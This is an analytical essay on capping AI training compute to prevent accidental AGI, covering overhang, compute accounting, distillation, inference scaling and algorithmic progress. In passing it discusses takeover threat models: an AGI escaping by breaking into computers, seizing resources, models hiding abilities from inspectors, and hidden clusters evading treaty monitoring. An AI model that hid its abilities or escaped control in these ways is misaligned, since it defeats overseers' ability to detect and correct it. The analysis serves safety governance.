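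Enforcing a cap creates dangers of its own, which count against the assumption that nothing offsets the cap's benefit. Carlsmith worries most about concentration of power. Within a country, a regulator can approve or forbid AI projects without owning any AI, much as aviation authorities certify aeroplanes without building them. But there is no neutral body that rival countries would all trust with their secrets, so enforcement could fall to a single international project or to one country strong enough to force the others to comply. He also fears that democracies could lose a lead to authoritarian states that restrict themselves less. Still, he says that if humanity's survival requires slowing down, people who refuse to do so are planning to die, and he supports serious work on restraint despite the dangers.

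A cap's effect on risk doesn't depend on its level alone. A higher cap may remove less risk but also create less, because monitoring a few thousand data centres takes far fewer inspectors than monitoring every home computer. A cap could also make an accident more likely or more harmful by changing which AI gets built or by letting unused chips and ideas accumulate.

### False confidence

People might also treat a legal limit as a safe one. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would be a guess, while limits on uranium mass are based on calculations and decades of experiments, but the two would look much the same in law. A developer who stayed under the cap might skip tests, give an unfamiliar program access to the internet, or ignore odd behaviour because a model of that size is supposed to be harmless.

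Economists call this risk compensation. In 1975 Sam Peltzman argued that American drivers had largely cancelled out the benefit of safer cars by driving more dangerously. Many later studies found little or no such effect, so we can't assume that every safety measure defeats itself, but it can happen. For example, if aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, hardly anyone would fly, and fewer people would die in crashes than do now.

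In the worked example, lowering the cap from 10¹⁴ to 10⁹ FLOP/s reduces the chance that an AGI is possible from 78 to 37 percent, a factor of 2.1. Carelessness would cancel this reduction only if it more than doubled the chance that someone accidentally builds an AGI when one is possible. A tenfold cut from 10¹⁴ to 10¹³ FLOP/s lowers the chance that an AGI is possible only from 78 to 69 percent, so carelessness would cancel it by making such an accident about 12 percent more likely.

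A driver who feels safer wearing a seat belt can drive faster, but a developer who feels safer under a cap still can't legally exceed it. Any extra risk has to come from somewhere else, such as weaker testing or more people training models just under the limit. Rules for runs below the cap can reduce some of that risk. Under MIRI's treaty, inspectors would check runs of 10²² FLOP or more and could pause any that worried them. Below that threshold, the only safeguard would be developers' own caution, and a gaming card can do 10²² FLOP of training in about four years.

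## How a cap could increase the risk

People who feel protected by a cap may take more chances, but better rules could correct that. In *The Fatal AGI Hardware Gap*, Cogliati argues that even if everyone were careful, lowering a cap could guarantee that any AGI people still manage to build is harmful.

### The fatal gap

The post compares the least hardware that could run any AGI with the least that could run an ethical one, able to avoid harming other beings. The argument goes like this:

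1. Start with the smallest possible ethical AGI.
2. Delete the parts it needs only for ethics, such as the part that works out which atoms other beings are using. It can now grab any atoms within reach.
3. The result is smaller and simpler but still an AGI, so the minimum for any AGI is lower than the minimum for an ethical one.
4. A cap between the two minimums therefore allows AGI but not ethical AGI.

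Suppose the simplest AGI needs 10¹² FLOP/s and the simplest ethical AGI needs 10¹³. A cap of 3 × 10¹² would allow only unethical AGI, while a cap of 10¹⁴ would allow both kinds and a cap of 10¹¹ would allow neither.

An ethical AGI is still an AGI, so it needs at least as much hardware as the simplest AGI. Cogliati accepts that the minimum hardware could be the same for both, if the smallest AGIs work out ethics more or less automatically or if ethics is easy to add.

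Removing the ethics from a program might save very little compute. According to Cogliati's own 2023 post, *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?*, an escaping AGI would probably need fluent language or a useful model of its surroundings. A program trying to take people's atoms has to know where the people are and what they will defend, or they will stop it. A program that leaves people alone would need mostly the same knowledge. The two would differ mainly in how they use it, and a rule against doing harm could be short.

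On the other hand, following the rule could take a lot of compute. The 2023 post lists three ways an AGI could go wrong: not caring whether it prevents deaths, using up much of the universe's resources, and "helping" people without their consent. To avoid all three, an AGI has to check its plans for side effects and ask people what they want. A ruthless AGI can skip both. Nobody knows whether this extra work would double the compute needed or multiply it by a thousand.

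Today's language models learn what people consider right and wrong from the same text as everything else, which suggests that knowledge of ethics, at least, takes little extra compute. But an AGI can know what is right without caring about it. A. Nobody, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that human morality is an evolutionary adaptation and that intelligence alone doesn't produce it. If so, an AGI won't become ethical just by getting smarter, and someone has to work out how to make it ethical. That makes an ethical AGI hard to design, but it doesn't show that building one requires more compute.

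The argument also leaves out control. An AGI that stops when told to and asks before it acts could be fairly safe without being able to judge what harms others. In 2023, Cogliati worried about an AGI that is "neither controllable nor ethical". If obedience needs less hardware than ethics, a cap set between the two levels would still allow an AGI that people could control, though how ethically it acted would depend on its owners.

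### When a lower cap does harm

Even if the gap exists, a cap inside it may be better than a higher one, because it makes an AGI less likely. Suppose under the higher cap there is a 50 percent chance that somebody creates an AGI, and a 90 percent chance that such an AGI is bad. The risk is 0.5 × 0.9, or 45 percent. Under a lower cap inside the gap, every AGI is bad, so the risk is the chance that somebody creates one. The lower cap is worse only if that chance is above 45 percent.

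| Chance that an AGI under the higher cap is bad | Risk under the higher cap | The lower cap does harm if the chance of an AGI falls from 50% to no less than |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 90% | 45% | 45% |
| 99% | 49.5% | 49.5% |

A reader of the post objected that if a cap is high enough to allow a superintelligence, "we're dead", and the gap changes nothing. Cogliati agreed, provided a randomly created superintelligence is practically certain to be unethical. But he argued that if people had, say, a 10 percent chance of surviving one, a cap in the gap would remove that chance. The reader replied that the odds of getting a safe one at random are infinitesimal.

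The reader is right that the gap hardly matters if good outcomes are that rare. At 99 percent, the lower cap has to reduce the chance of an AGI by only half a percentage point to be worth having. Cogliati's view is close to this. In his 2023 post, he considers deadly or restrictive outcomes likely, and in a discussion of why no alien AGI has reached Earth, jrincayc suggested that AGI may be "almost always deadly". However, developers train models to behave well and discard many that don't, rather than picking programs at random. This should make a good outcome more likely than the reader thinks, even for an AGI the developers didn't expect.

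So far the calculation assumes that the lower cap falls inside the gap, but nobody knows where the gap is. The even spread from the worked example, in which each order of magnitude is equally likely to contain the minimum for an AGI, can take this into account. Suppose an ethical AGI needs a thousand times the speed of the simplest one, and that a government lowers its cap from 10¹⁴ to 10¹³ FLOP/s:

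- There is an 8 percent chance that the simplest AGI needs between 10¹³ and 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. The lower cap makes AGI impossible in this case. Any AGI under the old cap would have been unethical, so the risk falls by 8 percentage points.
- There is also an 8 percent chance that the simplest AGI needs between 10¹⁰ and 10¹¹ FLOP/s, and the simplest ethical one between 10¹³ and 10¹⁴. The lower cap now rules out only the ethical kind. People lose their 10 percent chance of a good AGI, which raises the risk by 0.8 points.

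The cut therefore lowers the risk by about 7 points overall. This assumes that somebody builds an AGI wherever one is possible, but a smaller chance of that would shrink both the gain and the loss. With these numbers, a small cut does harm only if the minimum is more than ten times as likely to lie around a thousandth of the cap as around the cap itself. Someone would need to know a lot about AGI to believe that. The gap is a poor reason to keep a cap high while both minimums are unknown, though it would be grounds for caution if people ever located them.

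The reader who thinks that the minimum falls over time also understands MIRI's position to be that an ethical AGI currently needs infinite hardware, because nobody knows how to make one at all. If that is right, the gap has no upper end, and people would still be in the gap even without a cap. The gap therefore can't be a reason to prefer a higher cap.

The reader also imagined that an ethical AGI now needs a thousand times as much hardware as the simplest AGI, and that progress in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, reduces this to twice as much. A ban that gave researchers time for such work would then be useful. Cogliati, who was thinking of the least hardware an ethical AGI could ever need, agreed that things would be quite different once people know how to create one. The minimum with today's knowledge matters more for setting a cap now, since a developer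 can't accidentally build an ethical AGI that nobody knows how to write.

### Chips and ideas that pile up

A cap could also make things worse when it ends. If the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP were suddenly lifted, the data centre with 100,000 H100s could spend 100 days on a run of 8.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 850 times the limit. Better methods discovered while the cap was in force would make the jump in ability even bigger. This unused potential is called an overhang.

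AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* explains that an overhang leads to rapid progress only if the cap ends or fails suddenly and developers can catch up with where they would have been without it. A cap could easily end suddenly if the law expired, a court struck it down, or a government repealed it for fear of a rival country.

How well developers could catch up is less clear. A team that jumps straight to a 10²⁸ FLOP run misses the lessons it would have learned from a 10²⁷ FLOP run the year before. AI companies also use today's models to earn money, attract researchers and speed up their work, so a company that stopped developing larger models would have less money, fewer researchers and slower progress. AI Impacts expects something between full catch-up and a return to the old pace. Even partial catch-up would be dangerous, because it could rush developers through the last stages before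 a dangerous AI, when time for safety work is most valuable.

AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* finds no such examples. That is mildly reassuring, but *Cruxes for overhang* argues that history probably contains no good comparison, meaning a technology that depended on a steadily growing input until something outside it forced a pause.

People also disagree about how much new chips would add. In a discussion of *Against argument from overhang risk*, a reader supposed that a three-year pause would bring three generations of gaming cards, each four times as good as the last, so the same money would buy 64 times as much compute. That seems far too high. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* uses a growth rate of about 1.3 times a year for compute per dollar, which gives a factor of about 2.2 over three years. Most of the jump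 would come from chips that people already have when the cap begins.

Some people cite overhang as a reason to build AGI soon, while there are fewer chips to run it on. Byrnes quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who wrote in 2023 that shorter timelines were more likely to bring a slower takeoff "due to less of a compute overhang". Byrnes replies that it is much too late to avoid an overhang this way. If one gaming card can run an AGI, people already own plenty of suitable hardware, and he notes that they had apparently bought 130,000 RTX 4090s by early 2023.

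This is a good answer to the argument for hurrying, but it doesn't help the case for a cap on training, since an AGI that escaped could use those cards. It also depends on Byrnes's low estimate. If Cannell is right that one AGI needs about 1,000 cards working together, cards in separate homes are of little use to it, and each new data centre adds to the danger.

A cap on hardware creates less of an overhang than a cap on training. Cogliati's 2023 post proposes to stop making powerful chips and remove the existing ones, so fewer would be left to use when the limit ended. But *The Closing Window* warns that governments expecting a ban might stockpile chips beforehand, and a long public debate would give them time to do it.

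AI Impacts suggests avoiding a sudden end to the cap by raising the limit gradually, or by testing large training runs for safety instead of banning them. One proposal from 2023 would raise its limit a little every day. If the treaty's limit doubled every year, it would take almost ten years to reach 8.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and researchers could study each size of model before anyone trained a much larger one. A gradual rise prevents a jump only while countries comply, since a country that left the treaty could use all its chips at once. A rising limit also eventually reaches the dangerous level, so somebody needs the power to stop the increases if safety research falls behind.

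### A push towards methods that need less compute

While a cap lasts, developers can't improve their models by making training runs bigger, so they have more reason to look for better methods, some of which might make AGI possible under the cap. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* describes it as plausible that strong caps would push researchers towards innovations that take less compute to develop and that work well in models trained with less.

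Methods that need less compute would be harder to monitor, because people could use them outside large data centres. *The Closing Window* predicts that limits on compute will become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card is ever enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. It also describes algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, so people would still know these methods if the cap were later lowered.

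Byrnes points out that people already do far more experiments on small clusters than on large ones. A university group or a startup could discover a much more efficient learning method and then develop that method to human level on its existing computers. A cap would send more talented researchers into this kind of work. Developers could also let finished models run longer on each problem. This makes current reasoning models more capable, and a cap on training would not limit it.

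AI Impacts doubts that developers can easily replace scale with better algorithms. People who are good at running huge training jobs may not be good at inventing algorithms, and a company that could have improved its methods faster would probably have done so already. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* also attributes 88 percent of the estimated past gains, measured on a logarithmic scale, to changes that help most in large training runs.

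Models can still be improved without more compute. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) tested improvements that help models of any size and found that, in small language models, their combined effect could equal that of up to 3.5 times as much compute. If a cap led to new improvements of that size, and they carried over to an AGI, a tenfold cut in compute would have the effect of a cut of only about threefold.

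### What happened when China ran short of chips

The best real-world test comes from China, because the United States has restricted its access to advanced AI chips since October 2022. Kyle Chan testified to a US House committee that Chinese AI companies had resorted to algorithmic and engineering solutions because they lacked the computing power and money of their American rivals.

Research papers show a similar pattern. For *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of AI papers from 2022 to 2025 for topics such as compressing models, saving memory and training with less compute. After the controls began, Chinese work on these topics grew relative to American work. But the comparison uses the number of contributions rather than their share of each country's research. Chinese AI research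 was growing quickly overall, so some of the increase could have happened without the controls.

Chinese models perform better than their compute would suggest. Huxiu's *美国AI专家实地考察中国实验室* (2026), which describes a visit by American AI specialists to 14 Chinese AI and robotics companies, puts China's usable AI compute at an eighth of America's. It says that Chinese models are only six to eight months behind, when scaling laws would predict more than two years, and estimates that Chinese developers get four to seven times as much ability from each unit of compute as those laws predict. Even if the top of that range is right, China's effective compute would still be slightly less than America's.

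Scarcity may not be the main cause of this efficiency. Gregory Allen, in testimony to another House committee, traced some of DeepSeek's methods to High-Flyer, the trading firm it grew out of. Such firms work intensively to make their own data centres faster, whether or not chips are scarce. Chinese developers have also learned from American models. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening* that US agencies accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, although analysts say this does not fully explain their progress.

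Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) looked at whether companies with a tenth of the compute can catch up. It found no good reason to expect them to invent better methods faster than companies with more compute. Modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from OpenAI and Google, which had plenty of compute. Copying published ideas helps both groups. Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, helps the companies with less compute more, and Epoch AI guesses that it shrinks the gap by a factor of several, but less than ten.

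News from November 2026 fits this account. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.AI fell behind schedule on a model with about 3 trillion parameters, partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation. In the same month, Z.AI released a model with 750 billion parameters that it says matches others with 2 to 3 trillion. Its competitor Moonshot expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses access to chips abroad. Scarcity seems to have encouraged efficient designs, but it has also slowed these companies.

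Chang (2026), in *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China’s trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown*, describes Chinese developers moving further into very large models despite US restrictions. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* credits DeepSeek with real advances in efficiency, but concludes that Chinese companies are largely keeping pace with similar American advances. If scarcity strongly accelerated the discovery of efficient methods, Chinese companies should be well ahead.

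Under the export controls, Chinese companies can copy ideas and answers from richer competitors, but under a worldwide cap nobody could legally train a stronger model for others to copy. Developers could still distil models trained before the cap, which would help them get similar abilities from less compute. They would have more trouble going beyond those models, which an accidental AGI would probably require.

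A cap that leaves out a large country could also make chips harder to track. Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) cites experts who say the newest restrictions limit China's access to chips in the short term but give it another reason to develop its own. *The Closing Window* notes that tracking new chips is feasible today because so few factories make them. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a study of thirty semiconductor companies, which found that those affected by export controls spent more on research and filed more patents. If this continues, a country outside the agreement could produce its own advanced chips, and foreign inspectors would have no record of where those chips went.

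## What a limit has to count

Even inspectors with a complete record of the world's chips would need a rule for deciding when someone has exceeded a limit. People could get around a limit on each machine by joining machines together, or a limit on each training run by building one model on top of another.

### Joining weak machines

In *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?*, Cogliati points out that people could exceed any safe limit by clustering computers that are each below it. The legal limit therefore has to be lower than the level believed dangerous, and he suspects it must be at least a thousand times lower.

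Cogliati's own examples require a larger margin. About 6,000 Raspberry Pis would match the speed of Watson, which he considers probably dangerous, so a limit a thousand times below Watson would still allow the Pi, but he wants desktop computers to be substantially weaker than a Pi. He also doubts that banning only graphics chips would be enough, because people can build clusters from ordinary processors.

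Any margin built into a compute limit is a guess about how many machines someone could gather and make work together. Home computers linked over the internet share data more slowly than the same number of machines cabled together in one building. This matters more for training than for running a finished model, because training with current methods needs much faster connections.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would leave groups of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. At 989 trillion FLOP/s each, they would reach the treaty's limit for a training run in about two years:

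16 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ = 1.58 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s

10²⁴ ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) = 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 730 days

MIRI says a run that long would be unprecedented and that someone might detect it. The figure assumes chips working at full speed with 16-bit numbers. An H100 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so it could also meet this schedule at half of its full 8-bit speed, which is more realistic. More chips shorten the time in proportion:

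| H100s working together | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 730 days | 200 years |
| 160 | 73 days | 20 years |
| 1,600 | 7.3 days | 2 years |
| 16,000 | 18 hours | 73 days |

Someone who secretly connected a hundred legal groups of 16 chips could therefore finish a forbidden run in about a week. The treaty tries to prevent this by counting chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, have fast enough connections, or are networked by their owners to work on the same task. It also forbids moving chips between sites to avoid monitoring. But Scher and colleagues think that clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find, and they are unsure about clusters of 1,000. A group that hid 160 chips could finish the same run in ten weeks.

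A limit on each run also doesn't restrict the number of runs. If every legal run had a 0.1 percent chance of producing an accidental AGI, a hundred independent runs would have about a 10 percent chance of producing at least one, and a thousand would have about a 63 percent chance.

### Dalrymple's rules for training runs

David Dalrymple (known online as davidad) proposed a more complete set of rules in *Compute Thresholds* (2023). They are meant to prevent a "lab leak", an accident that happens while a model is still in training. The proposal sets two thresholds but gives no figure for either. Inspectors must oversee a training run as it happens if it exceeds the lower one, the Frontier threshold. Training above the higher one, the Horizon threshold, is forbidden by default.

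The inspectors would work for governments or an international body. They should have experience with advanced AI, but no past or present conflict of interest with the company they inspect. They would test the model for dangerous abilities at several points during training, using a fixed share of the run's compute. They could pause the run at any time if they saw signs that the model was becoming too dangerous for the precautions in place. The company could appeal the pause. Dalrymple wanted written standards for precautions such as protecting the model from theft, but noted that most of them did not exist yet.

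These inspections could stop a training run before the model reached a dangerous level, which a test after training cannot do, but a model that hid its abilities could still pass them. Below the Frontier threshold, Dalrymple would allow testing after training, as long as the model's outputs had not yet reached people or vulnerable computer systems.

Both thresholds would rise slightly every day, to avoid an overhang. A daily rise of 0.19 percent, for example, would double a limit in a year. If someone discovered a way to get more ability from the same compute, a neutral international board of experts could lower the thresholds by a very fast vote. That would work only if the board heard about the discovery, and a company that made one would have a good reason to keep it secret.

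A company could exceed the Horizon threshold only by convincing a supermajority of the board that its safety measures were adequate and getting every country's representative to agree. This is stricter than exempting one international project from the cap, because each exception depends on the safety case for a particular run and any country could block it.

Dalrymple also proposed counting in "standard FLOPs", because an operation on longer, more precise numbers can contribute more to training. For example, a multiplication would count as 0.7 with 4-bit numbers, 1.0 with 8-bit, 1.2 with 16-bit, 1.3 with 32-bit and 1.33 with 64-bit. A limit of 10²⁴ would then allow 1.4 × 10²⁴ multiplications in the 4-bit format but only 8.3 × 10²³ in the 16-bit one. He said the weights were negotiable and should come from experiments that train models in different formats and compare how well they predict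 text. The treaty more simply counts either the actual number of operations or the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, whichever is higher, so using shorter numbers does not lower a developer's count.

### Counting a model's ancestors

The most important part of Dalrymple's proposal is its rule for adding up compute. A training run's total includes the compute used for any earlier model it starts from, any model that produced some of its training data, and those models' own ancestors. The count goes back to September 2021.

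A comment under the proposal explains the rule with an example of three models. Suppose a company trains model X with 8 × 10²³ FLOP, adjusts it with another 3 × 10²³ to make model Y, and adjusts Y with 10²³ to make model Z. Each run is below a limit of 10²⁴, but under Dalrymple's rule Z counts as 1.2 × 10²⁴, the total for all three runs, and is illegal.

The treaty limits this kind of further training, called fine-tuning, to 10²³ FLOP for models from before the agreement, but its definitions leave unclear whether compute is added together across successive runs. A developer might train a new model with just under 10²² FLOP, the level at which inspectors get involved, and then continue training it in a hundred more runs of the same size. This would still take sixteen H100s two years, so the limit on unmonitored chips partly makes up for the gap.

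Distillation is harder to count because the new model, or "student", doesn't contain the older "teacher", although its abilities depend on the compute that went into the teacher. In a 2025 analysis written with Google DeepMind staff, Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early student model that kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance with 3 percent of the training compute. If that ratio held for a teacher trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the student would need only 6 × 10²³ FLOP, which would be allowed under a cap of 10²⁴ that didn't include the teacher's compute.

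For current language models, the saving is probably less than tenfold, but even a fivefold saving would make a cap much weaker than it appears.

Developers also train models on synthetic data, text written by other models. According to Epoch AI, generating such data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter of its pretraining compute budget. The EU's AI Act counts this compute, but Biden's executive order did not. Neither framework covers everything that shapes a model. The developers of Kimi K2, a Chinese model, used other models to generate practice environments with tools, tasks and marking schemes. Companies also train reward models, which score another model's answers during reinforcement learning, and Epoch AI says current rules leave out this compute.

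Counting every ancestor closes these gaps, but a cap based on this rule would also ban many harmless models and a lot of inexpensive research. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the children's stories that Eldan and Li used to train their tiny models, so under Dalrymple's rule, a model with 1 million parameters that can barely continue a story would count as using more compute than GPT-4.

Dalrymple's one exemption lets developers stop tracing their inputs if the model starts from random numbers and they can prove that all its training data existed before September 2021. This was reasonable in 2023, but the data is now more than five years old. Training a model on anything more recent would require newer web pages, and nobody can reliably tell which of those a language model wrote.

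The physicist Anthony Aguirre suggests a similar rule in Keep the Future Human's *Compute accounting technical details*, but his count stops earlier, wherever a person has significantly changed the input. This would spare many models that learn from edited text, but "significantly" is open to interpretation. A company could hire people to make small changes to a teacher's answers and claim that the student's count starts from zero.

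Aguirre also leaves discarded trial models out of the total. That makes sense if the total is meant to indicate how capable the final model is. But an accident could happen during a discarded trial, so a rule against accidents would also have to limit the number of trials.

### Reasoning models

Even a complete total counts every FLOP of training equally, however much it improves the model. When the EU drafted its AI Act, pretraining made up 90 to 99 percent of a model's training compute, according to Epoch AI, and a larger total usually meant a more capable model. Reasoning models have weakened that connection. They are trained, mostly with reinforcement learning, to work through a problem in many written steps before they answer.

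Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, a reasoning model that was probably built on it. GPT-4o scored 48 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and o1-high scored 77 percent. On the hardest problems in the MATH mathematics test, the score rose from 50 to 95 percent. The additional training probably took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pretraining compute, and Epoch AI estimates that the same amount of extra pretraining would have made almost no difference. Some of the improvement came from running o1-high for longer on each question rather than from the additional training.

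A regulator could give reasoning training more weight, much as Dalrymple weights number formats, but nobody knows what the weight should be. The benefit of reasoning training depends on how good the model already is and how well the reward model scores its answers. Limits based on pretraining loss, which Kaplan discusses, have a related weakness, because a company could stay within them while improving its models through reinforcement learning.

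backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, points out that Anthropic's figure of less than 10²⁶ FLOP for most of this year's Claude models includes the later stages of training. backslashN considers this very bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring compute, since it brings advanced models closer to the reach of clusters that nobody monitors. A reply points out that "most" leaves room for the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, to have used more. Sixteen H100s would still need 200 years to perform 10²⁶ FLOP, but a hidden cluster of 1,600 would need two.

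### Running compute

A cap on training also leaves people free to use as much compute as they like to run a finished model. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared the EU's AI Act, Biden's executive order and Britain's emerging code of practice, and found that none of their compute thresholds creates any duty for compute used to run a model. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has the same gap. They accept that the rules would have to cover running a model if that alone could cause a catastrophe, but they say this would take more invasive measures.

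Extra running compute can partly replace training compute. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, cites research suggesting that ten times as much running compute often helps as much as three to ten times as much pretraining. This gives him a rule of thumb:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pretraining + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of extra running compute

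Suppose someone trains a model with 10²⁴ FLOP, the treaty's limit, and then runs it with 10,000 times the usual compute. The formula gives 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, so the model would perform like one trained with about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Adding running compute to the training total would not solve this, because a single task uses so little. A model with 100 billion parameters uses about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. If it normally writes 1,000 tokens for a task, writing 10,000 times as many (10 million) would take 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. That is one 500,000th of the treaty's training limit. At full speed, 16 H100s could do it in about two minutes, though real systems write text much less efficiently. Aguirre therefore proposes a separate limit on how fast a model may run.

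Ord's formula doesn't hold indefinitely because, as he notes, many methods reach a plateau beyond which more running compute brings no improvement. In early 2025, a GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times the usual compute might have wasted most of it. But he said that companies were quickly finding ways to use more, and OpenAI had already shown its o3 model using 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model.

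The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has since measured these gains directly by giving AI agents different token budgets for the same tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved software engineering performance by about 25 percent. In its computer security tests, agents solved about 8 percent of the tasks only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. One simulated attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

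AISI also estimated how long a security task models can complete with an 80 percent chance of success, measured by the time a skilled person needs for it. For the most advanced models, this length rose from about 2 hours to 14 when the token budget increased from 2.5 million to 50 million. Over the past year, the trend in task length among leading models was also about 60 percent steeper when measured with the larger budget than with the smaller one.

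A developer could therefore test a new model with a small budget, find nothing alarming and release it. A user who spends more could then discover capabilities the test missed. That would be an accident even if the developer had obeyed the training cap and tested honestly. AISI recommends testing with several budgets and reporting whether performance is still rising when the test stops.

More running compute doesn't help on every task. In AISI's test of health questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. The gains were largest where agents could check their own work, for example by running code. AISI also found that newer models gained more from extra compute than older ones did. A training cap would therefore probably keep some of its value, because it would limit how well people could use their running compute. However, agents can also check their own work when breaking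 into computers, which is one way an AGI could escape.

### Teams of agents

The compute used to run a model can also run many copies of it at once. At peak speed, a data centre with 100,000 H100s could produce about 500 million tokens per second with a model of 100 billion parameters, enough for 5 million copies writing 100 tokens per second each. The 16 H100s that the treaty leaves unmonitored could run almost 800 copies. Real numbers would be much lower, because chips spend much of their time fetching data from memory.

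Several copies of a model can attempt the same task separately, which makes it more likely that one succeeds, or they can divide a large project between them. A cap on training doesn't limit the number of copies or how long they work together. An independent AGI could therefore be a team of agents, none of which would be dangerous alone. Testing a single copy might not reveal the danger posed by the team.

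Ord points out an advantage of getting ability from the compute used to run a model. If a model needs 100 times as much compute for each task, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies. The first AI at human level might even cost more than a human worker, which would give researchers time to study it before it became common. It would also be harder for the AI to keep running on stolen hardware.

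The advantage disappears if developers use the results of running compute to train the model. DeepMind did this with AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go. A network suggested moves, and a search program used the network to look many moves ahead. Together they played much better than the network alone. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves the search had chosen, so that it could play better without searching, and repeated the process.

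Language models can do something similar by spending a long time on mathematics or programming problems and then training on the correct solutions. Ord thinks repeating this could lead to explosive growth in ability, although the method is harder to use in subjects where answers are hard to check. A cap that counted only the training steps would miss most of the compute behind such a model. Dalrymple's and Aguirre's rules would count that compute.

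### Counting everything a company does

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each AI company log all the compute it uses, including what it uses to run models for customers and its own staff. This would avoid having to decide which computations belong to which model. The log would record the type of work, the chips and the model involved. The company would then publish how much of the total went to making AI more capable. In the paper's example, this share is 66 percent without a slowdown and 20 percent with one.

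A log like this would cover experiments, synthetic data and discarded trials, which a limit on single runs can miss. But if the limit applies only to the share of compute spent on capabilities research, the amount could still grow with the company's total. If that total grew by a factor of 3.3, the company could do as much capabilities research at 20 percent as it had at 66. Someone would also have to decide what counts as capabilities research, and a company under pressure would have a reason to label it as something else.

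Dean and Larsen acknowledge that their basic method could not withstand determined cheating, but argue that stronger audits could keep the error to about 6 percent. An error of that size may be acceptable for slowing a whole company down, but it is much too large to rule out a single dangerous run. Six percent of a data centre with 100,000 H100s is 6,000 chips, which could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about two days.

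## How better algorithms weaken a fixed limit

Even an exact count of FLOP measures only how much calculation a developer does. The same amount of calculation can produce increasingly capable models as researchers find better network designs, training procedures and training text. This algorithmic progress lowers the minimum compute currently needed to build an AGI. A cap that governments set below this minimum can therefore end up above it, even if nobody breaks the law.

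Suppose that an AGI would take 10²⁷ FLOP to train with today's methods, and that governments cap training runs at 10²⁴. The safety margin is then a factor of 1,000. If methods improve by the same factor every year, the margin lasts for:

years = log(safety margin) ÷ log(yearly improvement)

If a compute limit were set a thousand times below what AGI would need with current algorithms, a threefold improvement in algorithmic efficiency each year would close the gap in 6.3 years, and a sixfold improvement would close it in 3.9. These improvements must eventually stop because AGI requires some minimum amount of compute, but nobody knows how far current algorithms are from that minimum.

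### How fast methods improve

*Algorithmic progress in language models*, published by Anson Ho and colleagues in 2024, gives the older estimate of about threefold a year. They fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and its amount of training text, to results for language models from 2012 to 2023. They added terms to account for improvements in methods over time. By their central estimate, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months. The uncertainty ran from about 2 to 22 months, equivalent to improvements of 64 times and 1.5 times a year, respectively.

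Ho and colleagues estimated a higher figure, about sixfold a year, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025). They combined many tests into a single scale of ability so that they could compare models that had no tests in common, then estimated how quickly the compute needed to reach a given point on the scale was falling.

An experiment with small models gives a slower rate. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took a public training recipe and a public text collection from each of several years between 2019 and 2025, and trained models on different combinations. The largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, about a day and a half on a gaming graphics card. Newer text helped as much as multiplying compute by 12, and newer recipes as much as multiplying it by 3.7. If the two gains multiply, together they equal about a 44-fold increase in compute over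 six years, or 1.9-fold a year. Leading companies probably improve faster, since they also have private methods and data.

| Yearly improvement | Time to improve tenfold | Time to improve a hundredfold | Compute that would match a 10²⁴ FLOP run in five years, using today's methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 times | 3.6 years | 7.2 years | 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
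| 6 times | 1.3 years | 2.6 years | 7.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP |

After a hundredfold improvement in algorithmic efficiency, a legal run of 10²⁴ FLOP would produce a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today. The 16 H100s that the draft treaty leaves unmonitored could match a present-day run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about a week instead of two years. A single gaming card could do it in under four years instead of 380.

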